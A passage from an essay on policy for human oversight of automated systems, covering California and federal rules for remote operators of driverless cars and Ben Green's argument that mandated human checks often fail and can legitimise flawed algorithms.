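California regulates remote workers more directly. Its 2018 rules for testing cars without a driver on board required remote operators to hold the right class of driving licence and complete a training programme. A revision proposed in 2025 distinguishes people who drive remotely from those who only give advice. From July 2026, a separate law lets police issue a notice to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The law also requires that emergency workers at the scene be able to speak to a remote human operator.

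A licence rule might change who can do the job, but it probably would not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin. The agent worked in Michigan, and nothing suggests that the mistake came from not knowing that drivers must stop for a school bus. A better question, or training on unclear video, would more likely have helped.

Senator Markey's proposal has a similar weakness. After investigating remote assistance at seven companies, he announced on 31 March 2026 that he would soon introduce a bill on where the agents work, their qualifications and their connection delays. The bill would also require the companies to report on their operations, according to the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026). He also asked NHTSA to investigate.

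A strict rule on location could force Waymo to replace about half its agents, though there is no published evidence that agents in the Philippines make more mistakes. The reporting requirement could do more for safety if it covered error rates as well as the number of requests, because regulators could then find out whether location matters.

### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

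Most of these laws assume that a human check makes a system safer. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight. Some banned fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful".

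His first objection is that research suggests people are often unable to do what these policies expect, because they defer to bad advice, reject good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. His second is that requiring a human check that does not work can make a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can buy an algorithm that it could not justify using on its own, and point to the official who has the final say. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame that official, and the vendor can blame the official too.

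Green was writing about governments, but Uber's decisions in Tempe follow much of this pattern. If Uber had not been able to count on a human in emergencies, it would have had to fix the brakes or keep the car off public roads. The human check therefore helped Uber justify running a more dangerous car, in addition to failing to catch the software's mistake.

One reply is that human oversight works better in some jobs than Green's general conclusion suggests. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far more often than inexperienced ones. Their checks were still unreliable, but they would help some patients. A law that required checkers to have real skill and enough time could produce more checks of this kind.

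Others defend human involvement for reasons besides accuracy. Someone who loses a welfare payment or a social media account may reasonably want to explain the circumstances to a person who can change the decision. Even an official who is no more accurate than the algorithm can listen to an unusual case, give reasons and answer for the result. This argument is persuasive for appeals, where the person affected can provide new information, but much weaker for an overseer who approves hundreds of outputs an hour and never speaks to the people affected.

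Companies also might not be more careful without an oversight requirement. Some would keep the flawed system and save the overseer's wages. The blame might then fall more clearly on the company, but only if victims could find out what had happened and afford to sue. The moderators in Kenya had lawyers, outside support and extensive press attention, and they still waited years for a hearing.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency went ahead. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that benefits from the system. The process would take time and money, and would probably not be worth it for low-risk uses such as sorting routine correspondence.

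The burden of testing is easier to justify for a car on a public road. Under a rule like Green's, Uber would have had to test whether solo operators kept watching the road on a monotonous route before sending them out alone. The cars already had cameras, so a few weeks of recordings would have been enough to start.
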